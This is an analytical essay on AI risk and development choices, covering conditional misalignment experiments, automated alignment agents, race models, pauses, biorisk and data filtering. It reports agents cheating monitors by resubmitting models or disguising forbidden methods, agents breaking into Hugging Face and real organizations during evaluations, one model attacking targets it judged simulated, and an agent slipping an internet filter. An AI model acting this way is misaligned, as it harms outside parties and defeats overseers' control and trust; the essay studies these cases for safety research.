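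A model can also pass a test without recognizing that it is being tested, if the test leaves out the situation that triggers its bad behavior. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers to "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip" were misaligned.

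Dubiński and colleagues then tested some proposed fixes for emergent misalignment. Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations kept GPT-4o's misaligned answers below 0.4% on standard questions, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. But when the questions asked for answers in a format resembling code, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. Similarly, a model trained on 10,000 good conversations afterward passed the standard test but gave misaligned answers when the prompt looked like programming. Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness, because prompts in the style of the training prompt, even ones with the opposite meaning, brought the misalignment back. This happened less often when the model had learned from its own outputs or from examples that included reasoning, which is closer to how companies train models.

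A GPT-4.1 model trained on the educational version of the insecure-code experiment also became significantly misaligned when the questions contained cues from the training prompts, a condition the original study had not tested. These interventions still lowered the rate of misaligned answers when the cues were present, so Dubiński and colleagues think they may be worth using if developers know their limits.

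### Using AI to find the fixes

In August 2026 Anthropic reported on AI systems that search for training methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten problems that public tests can measure, including deception, reward hacking, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed methods, trained a small open model for about half an hour per attempt and shared the results.

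The agents tried to maximize a score based on how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each test:

improvement = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has made half the possible improvement, so it scores 0.5. The overall score was the geometric mean of the results on three to five tests, which is lower when progress is uneven. A method that scores 0.9 on one test and 0.1 on another has an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities, and they kept one test for each problem hidden from the agents.

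For all ten problems, the leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents improved a model on only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for one of seven problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because they could try again after seeing their results and the researchers couldn't, and because the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts. Still, the agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

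Monitors found that the agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, for example by submitting the same model again in the hope of a luckier score or by disguising a forbidden method. None of these attempts became a reported result, but one might have if an agent had tried harder to avoid detection.

The last experiment is the most relevant to advanced AI, because the model under training was slightly more capable than its trainer. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. The best result used only about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on that same audit, so the 65% partly reflects adaptation to the audit. Anthropic also acknowledges that nobody tested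 whether the gains would last through extensive later training, which is when Khursheed and colleagues saw good behavior break down.

Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues think that automated alignment research will fail on harder problems. They argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much of alignment research has no test that can settle whether an answer is right. Automated researchers could then produce convincing work with serious errors that neither they nor people notice, even if the AI is not trying to deceive anyone. The developers would believe that the next model was safe when it wasn't.

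### Reading the results for stronger systems

Development methods clearly change how current models behave. Copies of the same model differ by tens of percentage points on measures of behavior, depending on the text they are trained on, what their trainers reward and how the prompt describes the task. These measurements conflict with the claim that every way of building current systems is equally dangerous.

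People who expect the fixes to work on advanced AI can point to fixes whose effects spread beyond what the training covered. Good examples helped on questions that no training document matched, rewarding beneficial traits improved behavior in unrelated fields, and methods that Anthropic's agents discovered also worked on larger models. Developers can also watch how a fix performs as models grow, and change it when it weakens.

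The opposing argument is that each fix removes only the behavior people know how to look for. The clerks who recited the charter while ignoring it and the model that misbehaved only on fishing trips would both have passed ordinary tests. This problem is worse with more capable systems because they are better at recognizing tests. Emergent misalignment was also more likely in larger models, so a fix that works on a model with seven billion parameters may never have been tested on the serious form of the problem.

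The second case is stronger on whether developers can know that a system is safe, but it doesn't make the methods useless. A fix that lowers the rate of bad behavior both with and without the triggers reduces risk even if nobody can tell exactly how much remains. Testing the same fix on successively larger models, in test situations its designers have never seen, would help most. Few studies come close to doing this. Some use models with fewer than ten billion parameters, and studies of the leading models mostly come from the companies that sell them.

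### What went wrong at Hugging Face

Agents' behavior on real computers has provided evidence missing from the experiments. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in an attack that lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. In August, an independent investigation by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

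METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them more than to steal the answers. Khursheed and colleagues add that the agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task. If so, clearer rules would probably not have stopped them. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that training that rewards rule-breaking could be one factor. This is still a hypothesis, because nobody has run the same evaluation on comparable agents trained without such rewards.

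The accounts give stronger evidence that decisions about testing played a part. OpenAI ran many agents with hacking skills in an environment that failed to isolate them. After the attack ended, it took the company a week to trace it to the agents. OpenAI then contained them, paused some training and, as Axios reported in August, set out to rewrite its safety rules.

Anthropic had a similar failure. At the end of July, it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, the first in April. Khursheed and colleagues cite an Anthropic report of a Claude model that kept attacking real targets because it argued that they were simulated. Models in the scheming study behaved better when they thought they were being tested, but the same belief made this model more dangerous because it had decided that nobody real could get hurt. Anthropic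 halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside organizations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Two incidents are too few to show how often such failures happen, but they do show that careless testing can cause harm before a company releases anything. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports other failures by leading models acting as autonomous agents in tasks the researchers had staged. The models sabotaged code and assisted fraud, among other things, but no outsider was harmed.

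### Safety cases before training

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that safety cases should come before frontier training runs, when companies train their most capable new models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British regulators have long required something similar from the operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. Asking for one before training makes sense after the Hugging Face incident, because a check just before release would have come too late.

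A developer can make part of the case in advance. It can show that the training tasks don't reward cheating, that the test environment is cut off from the internet, and that someone will notice quickly if an agent gets out. It can also say at which stages it will test the unfinished model and what result would make it stop training. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, regular checks would often have let a developer stop training after the model had learned most of its task but before it became misaligned.

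The difficult part is predicting the behavior of a model that doesn't exist yet. The developer would have to argue from smaller models, which could be misleading. In the same experiments, Schreiber and Goldstein found no model below 200 billion parameters that became misaligned in both runs. A developer with only those results could have written a reassuring safety case for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3.1, which lost more points than any other model.

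## Competition between developers and the pace of development

A developer that writes a safety case before each training run spends time on work that doesn't make its model more capable. A rival that skips this work may overtake it. Developers can therefore reject a safer method even when they believe it works.

### A race in which each team sets its own safety level

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a contest to build the first powerful AI. It has four rules:

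1. Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

The number μ sets how much capability matters compared with taking risks. A team that drops every precaution gains one point, which is a large advantage if capabilities range from 0 to 1 but a small one if they range from 0 to 10.

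Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e = 0, teams don't care who succeeds, and if e = 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, and suppose that neither knows how capable either of them is. They start with the same safety level, so each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about a point. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth nothing, so at s = 0.8 it gains about 0.8 of a point. In return it accepts an extra point of disaster risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it 0.5 of a point. The cut pays, and the other team makes the same calculation. Both keep cutting until s = 0.5, where the gain equals the cost. This is a Nash equilibrium,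 meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. For n teams, the formula is:

s = μ / (e × n), or 1 if the result is above 1

In the equilibrium, the chance of disaster is 1 − s, which here is 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. Both would do better if both kept complete safety, since each would still win half the time with no disasters, for an expected payoff of 0.5. But if only one team kept complete safety, the other would have a reason to cut corners and win more often.

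The race is more dangerous when teams know their capabilities. If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, it sets its safety level at half its capability in this example, so weaker teams drop more precautions. The stronger team wins, with an average capability of 2/3 and therefore an average safety level of 1/3, which makes the chance of disaster 67%. If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger one's safety level is limited to its lead divided by e, which is 1 here. The capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, so the lead averages 1/3 and the chance of disaster is again 67%.

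The formulas give these chances of disaster for other cases:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity between teams and a bigger role for skill always lower the risk. Adding teams usually raises it, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. For example, when enmity (e) is 0.5 and the importance of skill (μ) is 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

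Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, merging teams and favoring lines of research in which recklessness brings little advantage. In 2013 they thought AI researchers effectively didn't know their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Companies now publish their AI systems' scores on shared tests, so they know much more about one another. The 2013 model of an AI race implies that this knowledge makes a race more dangerous.

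In the model, teams can't negotiate and no government sets a minimum safety level. A reader of *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, adds that teams need some safety for their AI to work in the real world at all. For example, a team would lose the race if customers refused to buy its agent because it deletes their files. But this incentive protects people only from failures that show up before a sale, and the first failure anyone sees might be a disaster.

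In Dafoe's mechanism, competition eliminates careful developers after they lose, whereas the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model give up caution in advance because they expect to lose otherwise. In both cases a safer way of building AI exists, but nobody ends up using it. Armstrong and colleagues assume that precautions reduce the danger, so their results support the claim that developers won't adopt safer methods, but are no evidence that all methods are equally dangerous.

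### Why some people want to race

One argument for racing is that a careful developer should reach AGI first. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, both say a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing AGI before authoritarian ones. Coxon says his former colleagues at Anthropic felt the same about getting there before less responsible companies. In the race model, a big lead does improve safety if the leader uses it to take precautions.

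The other argument is that restraint achieves nothing if a rival will not stop. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as letting the goal of reaching AGI first drive one's decisions about AI. They find four assumptions behind it:

- AGI is feasible soon.
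- Whoever controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world.
- A country's security depends on who gets that advantage.
- Somebody else is racing or probably will.

Supporters add that earlier AGI would bring earlier cures and growth. They also think that safety researchers need to study the most capable systems, so slowing AI would slow safety research too.

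Together these beliefs describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign payoffs to the outcomes, then change two of them. Only the order of the payoffs matters.

| What country A does | A's payoff if its rival holds back | A's payoff if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
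| Holds back, in the racers' view | 3 | 0 |
| Races, in the racers' view | 4 | 2 |
| Holds back, in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's view | 3 | 0 |
| Races, in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's view | 3 | 1 |

### What a race costs the winner

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because they think a race endangers both sides. Misaligned AI could take over, and so could a group of people who control aligned AI. A country afraid of falling behind might start a war to prevent its rival from winning. Rapid disruption could cause institutions to fail one after another, and people might hand over power to AI gradually because competition leaves them little choice. Better alignment would directly address only a takeover by misaligned AI. Reducing the other dangers would require laws, treaties and stronger institutions, which take time to build, and secrecy makes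 them harder to build.

AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence, which currently works because each side could still strike back after an attack. AI that located submarines and mobile missiles might make a first strike look feasible, and even a false belief that a rival had such AI could make commanders quicker to launch.

Racing also weakens the safety research that is supposed to make it acceptable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple picture from Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe while its most capable system stays within the range it knows how to handle. Tests can indicate that the next system will fall outside that range, but this helps only if the developer can stop. If racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it, so they learn less from it.

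They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because they doubt that the winner would dominate completely. AI may improve in many small steps, in which case only a very long lead would be decisive. Rivals could shorten the lead by stealing the model or sabotaging data centers. A sudden intelligence explosion might produce a longer lead, but it would also raise the risk that the winner loses control of its own systems.

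These changes alone don't show that a country is better off holding back. With the new payoffs, racing is still better if the rival races (1 instead of 0) and no worse if the rival holds back. The argument also depends on the claim that a rival is less likely to race against a country that holds back. Suppose the rival is certain to race if country A does, so A gets 1 by racing. If A holds back, it gets 3 if the rival also holds back and 0 if the rival races, so holding back is better on average if the rival's chance of racing falls below two in three. Someone who thinks the rival has already decided will reach the opposite conclusion. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race, since they think no country is.

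As evidence, they point out that governments were investing little in the most advanced AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that many leading models had public weights. They also cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no public evidence that China was racing to AGI. This was the situation in 2025, but a race could start later, partly because each side expects the other to start one.

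Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss two ways to hold rivals back. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", a proposal by Hendrycks and others, countries would threaten to sabotage any project that approached superintelligence. This might delay superintelligence, but if data centers became too well protected for covert sabotage, only missiles would remain, and a country might fire them because it wrongly believed that a rival was hiding a project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer agreements on testing and on limits to development, with inspections to detect cheating and penalties, such as severe sanctions, to deter it. They note that rivals cooperated substantially during the Cold War.

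### Technologies that people have held back

The history of other technologies gives some indication of whether agreements like these can work. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules that let most of the work resume. Many countries banned cloning babies after Dolly the sheep was born, and there is still no confirmed case of a cloned child. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine countries have them today.

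Katja Grace, who writes the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people often avoid or delay technologies, including some that would have been valuable. Her examples include gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, and geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate.

Other cases are less encouraging. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 included no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons program after signing it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, although most scientists in the field thought it was too soon to do this. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and nobody is known to have repeated his work on that scale.

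Skeptics reply that AI is much more profitable than cloning, that armies want it, and that copying software is far easier than enriching uranium. The ban on cloning babies meant giving up little profit. Supporters of limits answer that only a few companies can make the most advanced chips and that large data centers use so much electricity that they are hard to hide, which makes AI in some ways easier to inspect than a germ laboratory. That advantage would disappear if researchers learned to train dangerous systems on modest hardware.

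The cases also differ in purpose. Asilomar delayed the work until there were safety rules, so it is a good precedent for a pause but not for a permanent ban. A permanent ban on superintelligence would need to resemble the treaty against biological weapons, but with far better inspections.

### Plans for more time and less time

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to limit the harm misaligned AI could do, estimated how much the time and effort spent on safety would affect the risk. Plan A assumes an international agreement strong enough to slow development for about a decade. In Plan B, the American government helps its companies keep a lead of perhaps one to three years to spend on safety. In Plan C, the leading company spends its own lead of some months on safety. In Plan D, the company doesn't take misalignment very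 seriously, but at most a few dozen of its employees do, and they get a small share of its computing power. Plan E assumes almost no effort on safety.

Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover below 10% under Plan A, close to 50% under Plan D and well above 50% under Plan E. He also thought Plans A and B unlikely. These are one researcher's judgments, but they directly contradict the equal-danger claim. A world willing to carry out Plan A might also differ in other ways, such as having seen clear evidence of danger, so the extra time may not explain the whole gap between plans.

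*AI 2040*, a detailed scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes one version of the most ambitious course, in which the United States and China strike a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, heads the project, whose previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* is a recommendation, not a forecast. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes its central idea as a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries scale up slowly under an international deal.

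Economic output could still double every year under Kokotajlo's plan, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He calls the deal the least bad plan he knows of. Semafor quotes him as saying "We're not exactly de-growthers" and reports that accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, dismiss the fear behind the plan.

Rodriguez and Cox report in their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo that the plan's writers give it a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and that he still sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe if it does. Worlds that follow the plan would contribute about one to three percentage points to total risk. Most of the total depends on what happens in the other 80% to 95% of cases, where the plan is not followed.

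Readers of the AI Futures Project announcement on LessWrong disputed whether limits on data centers would be enough. One argued that researchers free to share ideas would probably find an algorithm so efficient that modest computers could run a superintelligence, and he wanted penalties for publishing such research. The project replied that its plan already includes serious efforts to slow progress on algorithms, and that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. A second reader saw a problem with secrecy, because if officials from both countries saw every discovery, each government could secretly run an efficient algorithm that only the two of them knew. Another participant preferred a version with much tighter limits on computing power, which he thought might give 15 to 30 more years by itself.

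### How long to wait

People who agree that delay makes AI safer may still disagree about how much delay is worthwhile. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) compares the risk from AI with other dangers that continue during a delay. Asteroids and nuclear war are state risks, which accumulate for as long as humanity stays vulnerable. Superintelligence is a step risk, which is concentrated around a single event. If that event goes well, superintelligence might reduce the other risks from then on.

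McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. At that rate, alignment would take about 50 years to solve. Delaying superintelligence then lowers total existential risk as long as each year of waiting adds less than one percentage point of risk from other sources. Ord puts the risk from natural disasters far below that, at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001 percentage points a year.

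Risks from human activity are larger. Subtracting Ord's 1 in 10 risk from AI from his 1 in 6 total risk leaves roughly 7% for all other causes this century. Spread evenly, that is less than 0.1 percentage points a year, so on these numbers waiting would be worthwhile for decades. But the risk may not be evenly spread, because new biological technology could concentrate it in a few years. McAleese calls his two figures very uncertain.

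Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a very different answer because he asks a different question. He considers only the interests of people alive now, and leaves out future generations. Without superintelligence, he assumes that they have 40 more years to live on average. With it, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, for an average of about 1,400 more years. If x is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it immediately instead of never increases life expectancy when:

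(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The condition holds for any x below about 97%. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation.

In his next model, people can wait while safety improves. The best delay is usually short, often a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high. By McAleese's figures, a year of waiting raises the chance of a safe launch from 50% to 51%. But Bostrom's 40-year life expectancy corresponds to a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, so only 97.5% of people would live to see the launch. The expected share who survive both the year and the launch would be 0.975 × 0.51, or 49.7%, slightly less than the 50% for an immediate launch. On these numbers, waiting makes sense for preventing extinction but not for maximizing existing people's life expectancy.

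The result is sensitive to the death rate. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day. That is about 0.8% of the world's population a year, far below 1 in 40, because many people are young. At that rate, waiting a year would leave 50.6% alive after the launch, so the delay would be worth it. The advantage of waiting would shrink as today's population aged.

Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the actual system to test, so in many scenarios he favors reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum instead want more time at every stage. Moving quickly would be especially risky if a rival were close behind when the system was ready to test, because the leader's lead would be too small to allow a pause.

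In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns readers not to fixate on the numbers and says the best timing overall depends on factors he left out. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom still reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Different preferences about timing also affect uptake. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the EA Forum, weighs the dangers of waiting against those of launching. It finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity to take, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept more. Better safety techniques could then lead such a person to launch sooner, which would offset some of the safety gained.

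### Speeding up protection instead of slowing everything

Differential technological development means advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. For example, a government could fund vaccine research before allowing AI systems that can design viruses, or require good methods for detecting deception before companies train more capable agents. McAleese recommends this approach because it lowers risk whether AI or another danger is the greater threat. It also needs less agreement than a halt, since a single donor can fund safety research without anyone having to stop.

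In the race model, a safety technique that did little to slow development would let a team keep precautions without falling behind. But research is hard to sort into protective and dangerous kinds. Methods that make a chatbot follow instructions reduce some misbehavior but also make it a better product, which attracts money for the next model. If developers use safety gains to build more powerful systems, as Cappelen and colleagues expect, faster safety research needs to be paired with some limit on capability.

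Bostrom lists many ways a pause in AI development could backfire. If it came too early, people might think it was pointless and refuse a later one. Development could move to less scrupulous countries, or into military programs with less public oversight. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so AI could advance suddenly when it ended, leaving society no time to adapt. Enforcing the pause might also require a powerful surveillance apparatus.

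Most of these objections concern badly designed pauses, and a treaty that covered military projects and chip production would avoid some of them. Others apply even to a well-designed pause. Preventing secret projects worldwide would require inspectors with powers that people could abuse, and the more dangerous each secret project is, the more power the inspectors need.

### What companies did in 2026

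Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The news site Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is nearly the same rule as in the race model with full information, where the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. The new version introduced safety roadmaps and risk reports, but it removed the precaution that would set Anthropic back most in a race.

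OpenAI and Anthropic later paused some of their training. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped one kind of reward-based training on its newest models for two weeks. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. AFP reported that the company began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. OpenAI therefore lost little time, and Anthropic's pause, which applied to its riskier training environments, also lasted only weeks.

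OpenAI went further after an agent in training got around an internet filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, the company said it would pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer, and reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

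These decisions are evidence against the strongest form of the no-uptake claim, since a company in fierce competition gave up a planned product because the model failed safety tests. But OpenAI was responding to harm or rule-breaking that its staff had already seen, and an agent that attacks other companies is a legal and commercial liability even if its developer doesn't care about catastrophe. The LessWrong reader expected this kind of safety to survive a race. A better test would be a case where a company stops because of a danger it has only predicted, while its rivals carry on.

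In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". But ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed a model on its own over safety and security concerns.

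The companies matched the easiest of the three commitments. Evaluators inside a laboratory may find problems sooner, but they don't require a company to slow down, so it can admit them without falling behind its competitors. Coordinating the pace of development is the step that would change the race, but it needs every serious competitor to take part.

On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and not enforceable in court. Its terms concern how the companies supervise themselves and don't limit how fast they develop AI. Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". An auditor could still make a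 later agreement on pace easier to verify, if the companies give the auditor access to their training runs and if Clayton's office or a future law attaches consequences to the findings.

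## Risks that careful development may not remove

Even if an audit confirms that an AI system does exactly what its users ask, a user could still ask it for help making a weapon. Companies could also use well-behaved systems to replace so many workers and officials that ordinary people lose their say in how society runs. Solving alignment would not remove either danger because neither requires misalignment, though developers still decide what a system knows and who can get a copy.

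### How much AI could add to the risk of an epidemic

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The participants then estimated it again under different assumptions about AI capabilities and safeguards.

According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert estimated the annual risk at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. It fell to 0.4% if the models also had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was mandatory. The last column of the table assumes that each annual risk stays the same for ten years.

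| Situation | Annual risk | Chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3% |
| Capable models | 1.5% | 14% |
| Capable models, with safeguards and DNA screening | 0.4% | 4% |

The experts thought equally capable models would be almost four times as dangerous without the precautions as with them. For misuse, this contradicts the claim that equally capable models are equally dangerous.

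However, only some of these precautions are choices about how AI is developed. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the companies that make synthetic DNA have to check whether a customer is ordering parts of a dangerous virus. The 0.4% estimate assumes both measures, so an AI company could not reach that level alone.

The figures are opinions about an event with no close precedent. They also concern a fairly low threshold of 100,000 deaths. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and an epidemic that killed 100,000 would be a disaster but would not threaten humanity's survival.

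Leading models now outperform expert virologists on the troubleshooting test, so part of the condition behind the 1.5% estimate has been met. But answering questions about laboratory work is different from helping someone do it. The research group Active Site ran a randomized trial to test whether access to language models makes people better at laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the results, which the generalists had predicted better than the specialists.

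The forecasters also expected that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from AI, the likelihood of an outbreak would only double. This makes sense if laboratory skill is one of several obstacles, since an attacker also has to get materials and avoid detection. The existing trial used models from mid-2025, so its reassuring result may not hold for newer ones.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

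A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for dangerous requests and block them, but it loses that control when it publishes the weights. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues note in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that at most a few hundred steps of additional training had consistently undone earlier protections. They tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, so that an attacker would have nothing to recover.

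An AI model listed key terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons, and software searched the training data for those terms. About 92% of the training documents passed this check and stayed in. A small AI classifier could examine the rest and keep the harmless ones, but the strictest version of the filter skipped that step and removed every flagged document. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

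O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. One of the models was trained on the unfiltered data. The researchers tested the models with a public set of multiple-choice questions that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge but contains no instructions for making weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder version that did not show the model the choices side by side.

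On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they showed no measurable loss of general knowledge. The researchers then attacked the models by training them on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing safeguards. Those safeguards, which developers add after the main training, stopped working even when the researchers trained the models on harmless Wikipedia text.

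O'Brien and colleagues also found that a model trained on filtered data could answer questions about biological threats when given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal response to harmful text, made this harder. But no combination of defenses worked when the researchers both trained a model further and gave it the relevant passage. They point out that someone who can find such passages with a search tool could read them without AI, which limits how much the model adds. The model might still help a reader who doesn't understand the passages.

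The models were far smaller and less capable than commercial ones, and stronger attacks might succeed. The additional training took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, so anyone able to do that could easily train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material is the larger obstacle, because the dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make, which might stop a lone amateur but not a government.

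Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on behavior. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise facts to help with a virus but no particular facts to be abusive. That explanation fits Tice and colleagues' finding that adding good examples improved behavior much more than removing bad ones. Filtering may therefore be a better defense against misuse than against misalignment.

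Filtering training data helps a developer that plans to publish its model's weights because it takes effect before publication, which can't be reversed. A developer that keeps its model private could also filter, then give approved biologists access to a separate database of the missing material. But a careful developer can't filter anyone else's model, so the risk still depends on the least cautious publisher, as Hendrycks and colleagues warned. According to O'Brien and colleagues, openly published models tend to lag only six to twelve months behind private ones.

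### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control of society even if no AI system tries to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, so they can't neglect human needs for long. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

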